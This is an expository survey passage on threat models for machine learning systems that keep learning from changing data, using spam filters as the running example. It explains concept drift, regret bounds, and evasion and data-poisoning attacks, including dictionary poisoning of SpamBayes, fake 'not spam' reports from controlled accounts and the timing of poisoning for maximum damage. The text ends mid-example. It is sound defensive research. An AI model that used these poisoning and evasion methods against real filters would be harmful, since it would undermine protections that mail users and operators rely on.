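# Adversary models for learning when data and attackers change over time

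## Changing data, online learning and threat models

Many machine learning systems keep learning after deployment. The operator of a spam filter or malware scanner, for example, keeps updating the model with new data that arrive every day. These data change for two reasons. People take up new products and new ways of writing, and some of those who produce the data want the system to fail, so they alter what they send once they learn what it blocks. An adversary model is a precise statement of what such an opponent wants, knows, observes and can change, and of when the opponent acts. Researchers in online learning theory, data-stream mining and computer security have each developed such models, largely using different terms.

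The running example is an email filter that retrains on its users' reports. Gmail's filters work roughly this way, learning from users who mark a message as spam or signal that they want a sender's mail (Kumaran, 2022, *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*). In the example, the filter is the learner, the process that produces genuine mail is the environment, and a spammer who tries to beat the filter is an attacker.

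### Concept drift and its kinds

Let x be an email as the filter receives it, for instance as a list of its words, and let y be its correct label, spam or valid. Statisticians treat each pair (x, y) as a draw from a joint probability distribution p(x, y), which determines how often each combination occurs. The data are stationary if this distribution stays the same over time, in which case mail from last March is as good a guide to next week's mail as mail from yesterday. Otherwise the data are non-stationary.

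Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, define concept drift as a change in the joint distribution between a starting point and an end point in the stream. The distance between these points is the drift's width. A single anomalous message does not count as drift, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) explicitly excludes outliers and noise.

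The joint distribution p(x, y) is the product of p(x), how often each kind of email arrives, and p(y|x), how likely an email of that kind is to be spam. Virtual drift is a change in p(x) that leaves p(y|x) unchanged. Suppose the mail provider opens in Brazil and Portuguese invoices start to arrive. This changes p(x), but an invoice that was valid before is still valid. The filter may still do badly on the new invoices because its training data contained so little Portuguese. Real drift is a change in p(y|x). For example, users tire of a newsletter they once wanted and begin to report it, so the same text now has a different label. Cerqueira and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect virtual drift from the emails alone, whereas detecting real drift typically requires labels, which arrive late or never.

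Changes in p(x) and p(y|x) often occur together. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026), a study of phishing detection, distinguishes four cases according to whether p(x), p(y|x), both or neither has changed. Fernando and Komninos note that when only p(y|x) changes, the operator has to rebuild the model but may have too little new data to do it well, and that a weighted mix of old and new data can help. When both change, the error may rise, fall or stay the same.

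A spammer can also cause real drift without any user changing their mind. Suppose 100 emails a day contain the phrase "meeting agenda" and 10 of them are spam, so p(spam | phrase) is 0.10. Spammers notice that the phrase gets through and send 90 more spam emails a day containing it. Now 100 of 190 are spam, and the probability is about 0.53. Some authors call deliberately caused drift adversarial drift, though they disagree on whether the term covers changes to a finished model's inputs or interference with its training data.

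Drifts also differ in pace. In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another at a definite moment; *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of consumer behaviour at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a time, as when two spam templates circulate together and the newer one's share climbs from 5 to 95 per cent. In incremental drift, a single version passes through many intermediate forms, as when spammers misspell a drug's name a little more each month. Some researchers classify this as gradual drift. Recurring drift brings back an old distribution, as tax season does every spring. The type of drift affects whether a filter's operator benefits from keeping old data, which mislead after a sudden drift but become useful again when an old distribution returns.

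### Learning round by round

Data-stream researchers usually ask how the data distribution changes, whereas online learning theory starts without assuming a distribution. In each round, the learner commits to a choice, sees the outcome, incurs a loss and updates. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses spam filtering as a standard example. The filter is a list of weights, one for each word in the dictionary. It adds up the weights of the words in an email and predicts "valid" (+1) if the sum is positive and "spam" (−1) if it is negative. The loss then compares the prediction with the true label, for example by squaring their difference.

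A spam filter receives an email whose only dictionary word is "invoice", which has a weight of 0.4. The email's score is therefore 0.4, and the filter delivers it because the score is positive. The user reports it as spam, which makes the label −1 and the squared loss (0.4 + 1)² = 1.96. Online gradient descent, the basic algorithm of the field, updates each weight by subtracting the slope of the loss times a step size. The slope here is 2 × 1.4 = 2.8. With a step size of 0.1, the weight drops to 0.12 and the filter still accepts such mail. With a step size of 0.2, it drops to −0.16, so a single report reverses the verdict. A large step size lets the filter follow real drift quickly, but it also lets a false report change the filter just as quickly.

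Without assumptions about the data, no learner can guarantee a small loss, since the outcomes might be impossible to predict. Theorists therefore measure regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of a stated comparison strategy, usually the best single choice in hindsight. Suppose an email filter chooses a strict or lenient setting every morning, and its loss is the number of complaints per thousand emails. Its regret is then its total loss over all days minus that of the better fixed setting.

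| Day | Loss if strict | Loss if lenient | Filter's choice | Filter's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | lenient | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | strict | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | strict | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | lenient | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | strict | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 16 | | 16 |

The best fixed setting is "strict", with a total of 10 complaints. The filter's total is 16, so its regret is 6. Picking the better setting each day would have reduced the total to 7, but *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit* calls meeting that standard "clearly a hopeless task" without some restriction on the comparison. Dynamic regret lets the comparison strategy switch settings, but it needs limits on how much the environment may change. Regret can also be negative. A filter that chose "lenient" only on day 3 would have had a regret of −3.

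The guarantees are strong when the comparison is fixed. According to *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010), online gradient descent with suitable step sizes keeps regret after T rounds within a constant times G·D·√T, where D is the largest distance between two permitted filters and G is the steepest slope of any loss. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This holds for every sequence of convex losses, including one that an opponent picks to do damage, so theorists call whoever picks the losses "the adversary". The term doesn't imply malice, and *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) notes that the losses might simply be draws from a distribution. It is therefore broader than "attacker" in the security sense, which means someone with a goal of their own.

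A real filter may never see both columns of losses in the table above. In the bandit setting, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines, the learner observes only the loss of the action it chose. On day 1 the filter would learn that "lenient" had a loss of 5 but not that "strict" would have had a loss of 2, so it could not calculate its own regret. Email filters often face this problem. A user who finds spam in the inbox can report it, but a valid message in the spam folder may sit unread, and the filter then gets no report of its mistake. To learn the losses of other actions, the learner must occasionally try one that looks worse.

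This ignorance adds surprisingly little to the learner's regret. For K actions whose losses over T rounds the adversary has fixed in advance, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) derives expected regret of order √(K·T·log K) and shows that no algorithm can do much better than √(K·T). With two actions, losses between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, the first expression is about 118, or 0.012 per round, ignoring constants; with a million rounds, it is 0.0012 per round. Low regret means only that the learner did nearly as well as the best fixed action. A spam filter can therefore have almost no regret and still be useless if the spam changes so much that every fixed action is bad by the end.

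### Evasion and poisoning

Security researchers start with the attacker and ask at what point they interfere. Evasion means changing an input so that a deployed model gives the wrong output. Poisoning means adding or altering data that the learner will use to update.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), writing from inside Google, describes both evasion and attacks on training data. One spammer discovered that when the same multipart attachment appeared several times in an email, Gmail displayed only the last. The spammer put an invisible part full of reputable domain names in front for the filter to read. This was evasion, which left the filter unchanged. Other groups attacked the training data by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping to shift the boundary the filter had learned. Bursztein counts at least four large attempts to do this between the end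 of November 2017 and early 2018.

Poisoning can work even when every label is true. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a study from 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter, on the assumption that an organisation retrains it periodically, perhaps weekly, to keep up with changes in the mail. Their attacker sends emails stuffed with an entire English dictionary. These are spam and go into the training set as spam. The damage comes from the way SpamBayes scores a word, which before smoothing is

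P(w) = s / (s + h),

where s is the share of the spam in the training set that contains the word w, and h is the same share for valid emails. Take 5,000 emails of each sort and a word that occurs in 10 valid emails and no spam. Its score is 0. Add 101 dictionary emails and the score jumps to about 0.91. A commoner word, in 100 valid emails and 10 spam, goes from 0.09 to 0.52. Ordinary mail full of such words starts to look like spam.

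In the experiments, 101 attack messages, 1 per cent of the training set, were enough to make the filter useless to most users. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this count somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the messages are very long. At 2 per cent of the messages, the attack contained more than six times as many words as the whole original collection. A narrower version targeted a particular email, such as a competitor's bid. With 300 attack messages and correct guesses at only 30 per cent of the target's words, it changed the filter's classification of 60 per cent of the targets.

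Retraining made the attack possible, and the same risk exists well outside email. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that operators of industrial plants often retrain their intrusion detectors on data from normal operation to account for drift in the sensor signals, and that this lets an attacker feed in false signals to hide a later attack.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

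That observation comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy NIST published in March 2025 that sets out a common vocabulary for such attacks. It classifies attacks on predictive systems, such as spam filters, by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge.

The goals correspond to three kinds of security violation. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's use of the service, as in the dictionary attack. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce the outputs they want, such as labelling an advertisement for pills "valid". In a privacy compromise, the attacker extracts information about the training data or the model. The boundaries between these categories depend on the classification scheme. Nelson and colleagues classify the attack on a competitor's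 bid as an availability attack because it blocks valid mail, whereas Vassilev and colleagues count poisoning aimed at a few chosen samples as an integrity violation.

Capability covers what the attacker can get at. The taxonomy lists six items:

- control of some training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the inputs at deployment
- control of the source code
- query access, meaning that the attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs
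- a "label limit", which is really a restriction: the attacker can supply training examples but has no say over their labels

Attackers range from white-box, who know the training data, the architecture and the settings of the learning algorithm, to black-box, who know little or nothing and can at most send queries. Those in between are called gray-box. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but analysts study them to see how a system performs in the worst case.

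A commercial spammer with some test accounts at the mail provider would be a black-box attacker who seeks an integrity violation and has query access and control of the inputs. A spammer who also runs a few thousand accounts that file reports would control some of the training data too, including its labels. Real attackers may need less skill than the research literature suggests. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, and none of the optimisation methods common in academic papers.

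### Why cross-validation fails

Engineers usually use cross-validation to estimate how well a filter will perform after release. They split the collected data at random into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and rotate until each part has served as the test set. Because all the test data come from the past, the result estimates future performance only if future data follow the same distribution, and both drift and attackers break that condition.

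Drift alone can make the estimate of a detector's performance much too high. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) tested Drebin, a well-known detector of Android malware, on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malicious. It measured performance by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught and has a maximum of 1. Ten-fold cross-validation gave an F1 of 0.85, while training on 2014 and testing on the four later years gave 0.47. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split almost always puts some member of each family into the training set, so the detector trains on relatives of the test malware that would not have been written yet in real use. Part of the gap may arise because cross-validation also trains on several times as many apps.

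The fall is steeper over a longer span. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained malware detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014. The best detector had an F1 score of 97.5 out of 100 on held-out months from those years, but averaged 47.2 on apps from 2018 to 2025, with wide swings from year to year. Nearly all of the decline came from missed malware. The share missed rose from under 2 per cent to 64 per cent, while false alarms became rarer. Haque and colleagues mention new Android interfaces and changing habits among developers as causes, but give most weight to malware authors adapting to avoid detection. The scores alone do not show how much each cause contributed.

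A partial remedy is to split the data by date, so that every training example is older than every test example. Kan and colleagues require this for a sound evaluation, and add that the test data should contain a realistic proportion of malware. Such a test measures how well a model performs after changes that have already happened, including attackers' responses to older detectors, but it cannot include their responses to a model that has not been released.

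*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) compares eight spam filters trained on 10,000 emails and tested on the next 10,000 by date. Without an attack, the filters performed almost equally well. The paper then simulates a spammer who knows every weight in the filter and can change a limited number of words in each message, starting with those that carry the most weight. The spammer inserts words that the filter treats as signs of legitimate email and disguises those it treats as signs of spam. After 30 to 50 changes, depending on the filter, every spam message got through. With fewer changes, the filters got worse at very different rates. A logistic regression with 20,000 word features held up clearly better than the rest, although the test without an attack had given no reason to prefer it.

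Biggio and colleagues tested a network intrusion detector with two values of a parameter that controls how closely the model fits individual training examples. The closer fit did slightly better on clean data, so an ordinary test would favour it, but it did worse than the looser fit once about 1 per cent of the training data came from the attacker. The looser fit's performance hardly dropped until that share passed 30 per cent.

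One proposal is to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, derive the best attack from these, and test the system on data that simulates it. The result is only as good as the assumptions about the attacker, and it is pessimistic to assume that a spammer knows every weight in the filter. The test can still estimate performance under attacks that are missing from the collected data, which resampling that data cannot do.

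### What a one-time threat model leaves unsaid

A threat model of this sort describes one attack on one model. Biggio and colleagues suggest extending it to changing data by letting the distribution of untouched mail vary with time and making the distribution of attack mail at each moment a function of that distribution. Spam would then change as legitimate mail changes, but it would not depend on what the filter had blocked earlier.

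NIST's distinction between training and deployment is hard to apply to a spam filter that regularly retrains on the mail it sorts. The order of moves also matters, because a spammer who can test a message on the updated filter before sending a million copies has an advantage over one who must commit before the update, even if their goals and tools are identical. Memory matters too. If the spammer tracks which messages got through and adjusts, the filter's past decisions affect the mail it receives, and a different filter would have received different mail. Ordinary regret does not account for this, because it treats the recorded losses as though they would have occurred anyway. Policy regret is an attempt to correct this.

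Attackers also change strategy. A group can evade detection for months, switch to mass false reports, and return to evasion once the provider gives those reports less weight, spreading a limited number of accounts over the whole period. A threat model could have correctly described the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability in the first campaign that Bursztein describes, yet given Google no reason to expect three more by early 2018.

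## Describing an attacker whose behaviour changes

A threat model that covers several campaigns has to state when the attacker acts and how their behaviour may change. A full description has six items:

- the goal, and the period over which the attacker pursues it
- knowledge of the learning algorithm, the current model and the data
- the channel, meaning what the attacker can touch: inputs, labels, rewards or the set of participants
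- what the attacker observes, and how soon
- the budget, per round, in total or as a share of the data
- how the attacker's strategy may change

Security researchers call the channel and the budget together the attacker's capability. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) treats control of the samples and control of their labels as separate capabilities. Biggio and colleagues also ask which features of a sample the attacker can change and by how much, since the altered sample must still serve the attacker's purpose. For example, a phishing email without a link is useless to its sender. Participants matter in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send in their updates, because an attacker can send malicious ones, as NIST's taxonomy notes.

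Whether an attacker's budget is set per day or in total matters as much as its size. Suppose a filter receives 10,000 genuine emails a day and retrains every night on that day's mail. A spammer who can add 100 emails a day for 100 days contributes about 1 per cent of each night's training data, the share at which Nelson and colleagues found SpamBayes useless. If the spammer instead has a total budget of 10,000 emails, they can send them all on one day and supply half of that night's data.

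Attackers with the same channel can still differ in what they know, where they can insert examples and what they want. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) compares two who both add examples to a stream. The "semi-online" attacker knows the whole stream in advance, can insert examples anywhere and cares only about the final model. The "fully-online" attacker knows only the stream so far, can insert examples only at set positions and wants to raise the learner's loss on clean data throughout.

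### One round in symbols

Let P_t be the distribution of genuine data in round t, and let θ_t be the learner's model at the start of the round, such as a spam filter's list of word weights. A round has five steps:

1. The environment draws an email and its correct label, z_t = (x_t, y_t), from P_t.
2. The attacker chooses a_t, which replaces z_t or joins it in the stream.
3. The learner sees the email, without its label, and acts by delivering or blocking it.
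4. The learner observes feedback, such as a user's report, which may be false.
5. The learner updates its model to θ_{t+1} = f(θ_t, d_t), where f is the learning algorithm and d_t is everything the learner received in the round.

This is a more general form of a protocol by Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, in which P stays the same and the attacker may alter each item as it arrives. Their attacker knows f, the starting model and all data so far, but neither P nor the future data. The attacker has no fixed budget and instead tries to keep down a running cost,

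λ · g_nef(θ_t) + g_per(z_t, a_t),

where g_nef measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, g_per measures how much they altered the item, and λ sets the balance between the two.

An attacker who doesn't know P can estimate it from the passing data and replan every round, so not knowing P hinders the attacker only for a while. Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker who plans with an estimate does worse than one who knows P by at most an amount proportional to the estimate's error. If the genuine data come from a finite set, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n observations. The proof requires P to stay fixed, because under drift the attacker's old observations go out of date, as the learner's do.

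### How the order of moves changes the attacker

Suppose a spam filter has two sets of rules and picks one at random every morning. Email template A gets past only the first set, and template B gets past only the second. Two spammers have the same goals, tools and budgets. The one who has to choose a template before the filter picks its rules gets through on half of the days on average, while the one who sees the filter's choice first gets through every day.

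Several standard types of attacker differ only in when they choose or what they have seen by then:

| When the attacker chooses | Type |
|---|---|
| Before round 1, for all rounds | Oblivious |
| In each round, knowing the learner's past actions | Adaptive |
| In each round, knowing all future genuine data | Clairvoyant |
| In each round, after seeing the learner's current action | Corruption after the action |

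It also matters whether the attacker sees the genuine item before deciding to interfere, as the attacker of Zhang and colleagues does. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023), the adversary decides whether to inject an input before the genuine one appears. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) keeps this restriction even for an adaptive adversary, who may react to everything that happened in earlier rounds. Without this restriction, the adversary could wait for the genuine emails that would correct the filter and replace exactly those.

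The word "adaptive" has other meanings. NIST's taxonomy calls an attack adaptive if the attacker knows about the defences in place and takes account of them, whether or not the attack changes over time. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) uses the word for an adversary who sees a data sample before corrupting it. The equivalence concerns statistical problems with a single sample, so it does not carry over to a learner that acts in rounds.

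### Three sources of change

The attacker's move in round t can be written as a_t = π_t(z_t, θ_t), where π_t is the procedure the attacker uses in that round. The attack data can therefore change because the environment drifts, which changes z_t; because the learner updates, which changes θ_t; or because the attacker adapts, which changes π_t. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) criticises drift research for treating all changes in the distribution alike, whether or not an adversary caused them.

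Attack data can shift over time even when the attacker's procedure stays the same, because the learner's updates change what that procedure produces. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study a detector that keeps a running average of network traffic and raises an alarm when a new item lies further than a distance r from it. The attacker has what the paper calls "append" permission, which allows them to add new data but not rewrite stored data. The attacker wants the detector to accept a target item far outside the normal range, so they send items that lie just within r of the average, in the direction of the target. The detector accepts each one and moves its average towards it, so the next item can lie a little further out.

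In one version of the detector, each new item has weight 1/n in the average, so an attack item moves the average by r/n. With n = 1,000 and no genuine traffic in between, 3,000 attack items move it by 3r. If the detector instead starts from 1,000 items and gives equal weight to every item it has seen, the same shift takes about 19,000 attack items. The attacker follows the same rule in both cases, so the difference comes from the learner's update formula. Kloft and Laskov point out that unlimited memory also makes the detector slower to follow legitimate changes.

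An operator whose spam filter starts to miss more spam can try to find the cause by running last month's model on today's mail. If the old model does better, the update may have been bad, or spammers may have tuned their messages to the new model and stopped targeting the old one. If both models do equally badly, the mail has probably changed, but the comparison does not show whether the environment or the attackers changed it. To find out, the operator needs a sample of mail known to be genuine, such as messages from long-standing correspondents.

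### Opponents with and without a goal

In online learning theory, the description can omit its first item, the attacker's goal. *Online Learning* (2011) treats learning as a game between a player and "Nature (adversary)", whose behaviour can range from independent random draws to completely free choice. Goel and colleagues likewise let the "adversary (or nature)" make the first move. Regret bounds for the unrestricted case do not depend on the opponent's goal, so they apply equally to a criminal, a software fault or a change in fashion.

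In security, an attacker's goal narrows down what they are likely to do. A spammer wants their own messages delivered and may not care about the filter's other errors. They may even prefer a filter that works well against their competitors. When Biggio and colleagues derive the best attack from a stated goal, they also assume that the attacker acts rationally.

If a model gives the attacker no goal and assumes the worst case, the attacker can force even a simple filter to make mistakes forever. Suppose the filter blocks an email if links make up more than a share s of its text, and the correct value of s is unknown. The attacker always sends an email whose share of links lies between the highest share known to be valid and the lowest known to be spam. Whichever label the filter predicts, the opposite one is still consistent with some value of s, so the attacker can always make the prediction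 wrong. If the emails are independent random draws instead, fewer and fewer of them fall into the remaining gap.

The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force in this way when some rule in the learner's family is always right. It is infinite for the link filter. If s can take only 1,024 values, the dimension is 10, because the filter can choose its predictions so that each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining values.

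The injection model of Goel and colleagues lies between random and worst-case data. The adversary can insert any number of inputs into a stream of random ones, but the labels are always correct, and the learner may decline to judge an input. Declining is not penalised if the adversary inserted the input, but counts as an error if the input was genuine. Blanchard and colleagues prove a bound for a learner that knows the distribution of genuine inputs and sees every label afterwards. For the link filter with unrestricted s, the bound is 32 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, and the expected number of genuine emails left unjudged is at most two. This holds even if the adversary adapts. A real filter's operator knows the distribution of genuine mail only roughly, and the guarantees are weaker when the distribution is unknown.

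Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, give the attacker a goal but prove a result that does not depend on it. Their defender divides a budget among the connections in a computer network. The attacker earns a reward for every machine they take over and pays more to cross a well-defended connection. In each round, the attacker sees the defender's allocation before choosing a path, and the defender then shifts budget towards the connections the attacker used. Over time, the attacker's average profit approaches what it would have been against the best fixed defence. This result does not require the defender to know the rewards or the attacker to be rational. But the defender must be able to move the budget freely and survive individual attacks, so the result does not cover cases where one break-in is fatal.

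A defender who knows something about the attacker can do worse by ignoring it. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) modelled attackers with different knowledge and found that learning defenders did worse when they prepared for the worst case rather than the most probable one. A worst-case guarantee is still useful because it limits the damage when the defender's beliefs about the attacker are wrong, but a defence fitted to the probable attacker does better when they are right.

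### Stationary attackers

An attacker who always uses the same method falls between a worst-case opponent and a fully described criminal. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) calls an attacker stationary if they do not learn or adapt over time. It represents the attacker as a procedure A that takes the current model and a genuine labelled example and returns an altered version of the example. In the notation above, π_t is the same in every round.

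A stationary attacker can still respond to the learner, because the attacker's fixed procedure takes the current model as an input. For example, a spammer might always misspell the ten words that count most heavily against a message. Those words may change when the filter is updated, but the method stays the same. A spammer who changes methods every Monday according to a plan written in January is not stationary, but is oblivious, because nothing the filter does affects the plan. The definition of stationary also has to exclude the past from the procedure's inputs, because otherwise any attacker could count as stationary by being described as one fixed function of everything that has happened so far.

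Montasser and colleagues also study an online model in which the learner watches real attacks. In each round, the attacker receives a random genuine example, knows the learner's current model and sends an altered version of the example. The learner sees only the altered version, predicts the label and then finds out the true one, so every successful attack becomes a training example. The number of successful attacks cannot exceed the number of mistakes the learner could make on any sequence of correctly labelled data. For the best algorithm, it is therefore at most the Littlestone dimension. For the link filter with 1,024 possible values of s, at most ten attacks succeed, even if the attacker invents a new method each time.

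The bound assumes that some rule in the family classifies every permitted alteration correctly. If one does, the bound holds for any sequence of inputs, including under virtual drift, but under real drift there may be no single rule that is correct throughout. The bound also assumes that the learner finds out about each success before the next attack. If a spammer sends a million copies before the first user complains, they reach a million inboxes but count as only one of the ten successes in the learner's training.

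For the many developers who prefer to finish training before release, Montasser and colleagues suggest running the online learner against the attacker's procedure in private and releasing the first model that survives enough attacks in a row. With a Littlestone dimension of 10, the learner goes through at most 11 models. A model that the attacker beats more than 1 per cent of the time has at most about a 0.44 per cent chance of surviving 540 attacks. The chance that any of the 11 models passes by luck is therefore below 5 per cent, and the whole procedure takes fewer than 6,000 attacks.

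This guarantee covers only future attacks by the same procedure. Suppose the spammer misspelled ten words during the tests but puts the text into an image once the filter is in use. The 540 attacks that the model survived did not test it on images, and the released model no longer learns from its failures. A spammer who knew about the tests could also have held back the better method until after release. The online learner can recover from such a change as long as its assumptions still hold, though it lets some attacks succeed. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether a model fixed before release can have similar guarantees against attackers who change over time.

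### Three spam-filter attackers

The six items distinguish three spammers whose emails might look identical:

| | Fixed script | Prober | False reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Deliver a batch of emails | Find wordings that get through, then send many copies | Make the filter accept a later campaign |
| Knowledge | General experience of filters | The filter's verdicts on test emails | That the filter learns from reports |
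| Channel | Inputs | Inputs | Labels, through accounts they control |
| Observes | Nothing during the campaign | Accept or reject, within minutes | Where an email lands, before reporting on it |
| Budget | Emails sent | Test emails and test accounts | Accounts, and their share of all reports |
| Change of strategy | Only as planned in advance | New tests when emails stop getting through | Can alternate between reporting and waiting |

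The spammer with a fixed script is oblivious. If the script contains a new template for each week, the filter's operator will see sudden drift every Monday. Ordinary methods for handling drift are a reasonable response, because the filter can't influence next week's template.

The prober's method resembles an attack that Sethi and colleagues use in their experiments. The attacker first submits crafted samples and records which ones the system accepts (the exploration phase), then generates many new samples from those that got through (the exploitation phase). The attacker needs no more access than an ordinary user. When the operator retrains the filter, the prober can explore again, so the timing of the filter's updates affects when the spam changes. The probes can also end up in the training data. Goel and colleagues observe that in sequential learning a single inserted example can serve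 as an attack on both the current prediction and later training.

False reporters can use accounts that belong to other people. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes spammers who use bots to control large collections of compromised webmail accounts, and studies the fraudulent "not spam" votes that these accounts cast. Because these attackers see where the filter put a message before they report on it, they fall under corruption after the action. They can't tell whether their reports worked until the filter's next update, so if it retrains weekly, they get feedback much more slowly than a prober does.

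The same spammer can also move between columns of the table. Virus Bulletin (2010) reports that Microsoft sued a Connecticut spammer in 2003 for sending spam to Hotmail users. The case ended with a payment of $2 million and a promise to stop. Microsoft later sued again, also accusing the spammer and several companies of gaming Hotmail's filter by using fake accounts to mark their messages as "not spam". A description of this attacker based on the first case would have listed inputs as the only channel.

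### A legitimate sender who rewrites messages

Suppose a charity's newsletter keeps landing in the spam folder. Its staff send test versions to their own accounts, discover that the word "free" is the problem and remove it. The charity has the same knowledge, channel, observations and budget as the prober and changes its behaviour for the same reason. Only its goal is different. The subscribers want the newsletter, so the charity is trying to get the filter to classify it correctly, whereas evasion means getting the filter to make a mistake. By the definitions used here, the charity is part of the environment and not an attacker.

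The environment can react to the learner, so P_t may depend on what the filter did earlier. These reactions can cause harm that nobody intends. Suppose 200 emails a day contain the word "free", and half of them are spam. If the senders of 80 valid emails drop the word in response to the filter, 100 of the remaining 120 are spam, and the probability of spam given the word rises from 0.50 to 0.83. The filter now has good reason to penalise the word more heavily, which hurts the senders of the 20 valid emails that still contain it.

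A worst-case regret bound covers any sequence of emails, so it applies even if no one can tell the charity from the prober. A rule that penalises senders for testing and rewording their messages will punish both unless the operator can tell them apart. The filter cannot observe senders' goals, so its operator has to rely on indirect evidence, above all on whether recipients want the mail.

That evidence is open to dispute when some recipients want a message and others do not, or when the sender controls some of the accounts. In the Hotmail case, an associate of the spammer argued that the messages were not spam because many users had moved them out of their junk folders. The filter would have received the same reports whether they were correct labels from real users or, as Microsoft alleged, poisoning from phony accounts.

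## What attackers try to achieve over time

An attacker's goal includes a time as well as an effect. A spammer with one large mailing planned for Friday needs the filter to fail on Friday, while a competitor who wants users to leave the mail provider gains from every bad day. Let e_t(θ) be the share of the emails the attacker cares about in round t that a model θ misjudges. Three possible objectives over T rounds are:

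- error now: maximise e_k(θ_k) in one chosen round k, often the next one
- high cumulative loss: maximise e_1(θ_1) + e_2(θ_2) + … + e_T(θ_T)
- steering: minimise ‖θ_T − θ†‖, the distance between the learner's final model and a model θ† of the attacker's choice

Suppose one attack makes a filter misjudge 30 per cent of emails on the last of ten days and 2 per cent on each of the others, while another makes it misjudge 8 per cent every day. The first is better for an attacker who needs errors on the last day, as with the Friday mailing, but its daily percentages add up to 48, against 80 for the second. An attacker who wants to steer the filter toward particular weights may not want many errors. They may accept a filter that works well in general, as long as it gives the word "invoice" a positive weight.

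Attackers may also want their influence to survive updates made after they stop interfering, or want the harm to begin only some time after they stop. Other aims include wasting the operator's labels, triggering false alarms and maximising the learner's regret within a limited budget.

### Judging the last model or every model

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, separate two of these objectives. In their version of the semi-online and fully online attackers introduced earlier, both attackers know the whole stream in advance and may alter up to K examples anywhere in it, so they differ only in their goals. The semi-online attacker maximises f(θ_T), where f is a model's error on genuine data. This goal suits an attack on a filter that a company trains on a stream of emails and then sells. The fully online attacker maximises f(θ_1) + … + f(θ_T), which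 suits an attack on a filter that is in use while it learns.

The learner in the experiments was a linear classifier that updated by online gradient descent on a stream of 400 examples. Wang and Chaudhuri used four datasets: artificial points from two overlapping clusters, handwritten digits (1 against 7), pictures of footwear (sandals against boots) and the Spambase collection of emails. They tried a constant step size, one that decayed slowly (in proportion to 1/√t) and one that decayed fast (in proportion to 1/t). Without an attack, every learner was right more than 90 per cent of the time.

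Experiments compared several ways to choose which examples to alter. Repeatedly changing the most influential example, or searching for the best run of consecutive examples to change, generally did the most damage to the final model. For the fully online goal, the best method overall was to use part of the budget at the start of the stream and spread the rest evenly. Attacks that ignored the order of the data or only flipped labels did worse than the best of these methods. The attacks worked well on every dataset except the artificial one.

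The most damaging positions depended on both the goal and the step size:

| Step size | Semi-online attacker | Fully online attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End of the stream | Mostly the start |
| Slow decay | End of the stream | Mostly the start |
| Fast decay | Start of the stream | Start of the stream |

On the two image datasets, the attacker who picked examples one at a time spread the fully online attack more widely, unless the step size decayed fast.

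The fully online attacker gains more from altering early examples because they affect more models. In a stream of 400 examples, altering the 10th can affect about 390 later models, while altering the 390th can affect only about 10. If only the last model counts, it is better to alter late examples, so that few genuine ones follow to undo the damage. This advantage disappears if the learner's step size decays fast. By the 400th example the step is then 1/400 of its first size, too small for late poison to move the model much, whereas under slow decay it is still 1/20.

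Fast decay of the step size also made the learner more vulnerable overall, and final models were easier to attack than whole sequences of models. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that in both cases the result depends heavily on relatively few examples. Their data come from a fixed distribution, so the learner can shrink its step size without missing genuine changes.

### Poisoning as a control problem

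An attacker who plans ahead, even without knowing the future, may do best by causing less harm at first. Suppose a spammer has 100 accounts for two days, and each day an account can either send ten emails or file ten reports. The filter already has 1,000 reports about the spammer's template, of which 200 say "not spam". It delivers each email that uses the template with a probability equal to the share of "not spam" reports, initially 20 per cent, and updates that share overnight. Everyone who receives one of these emails reports it as spam.

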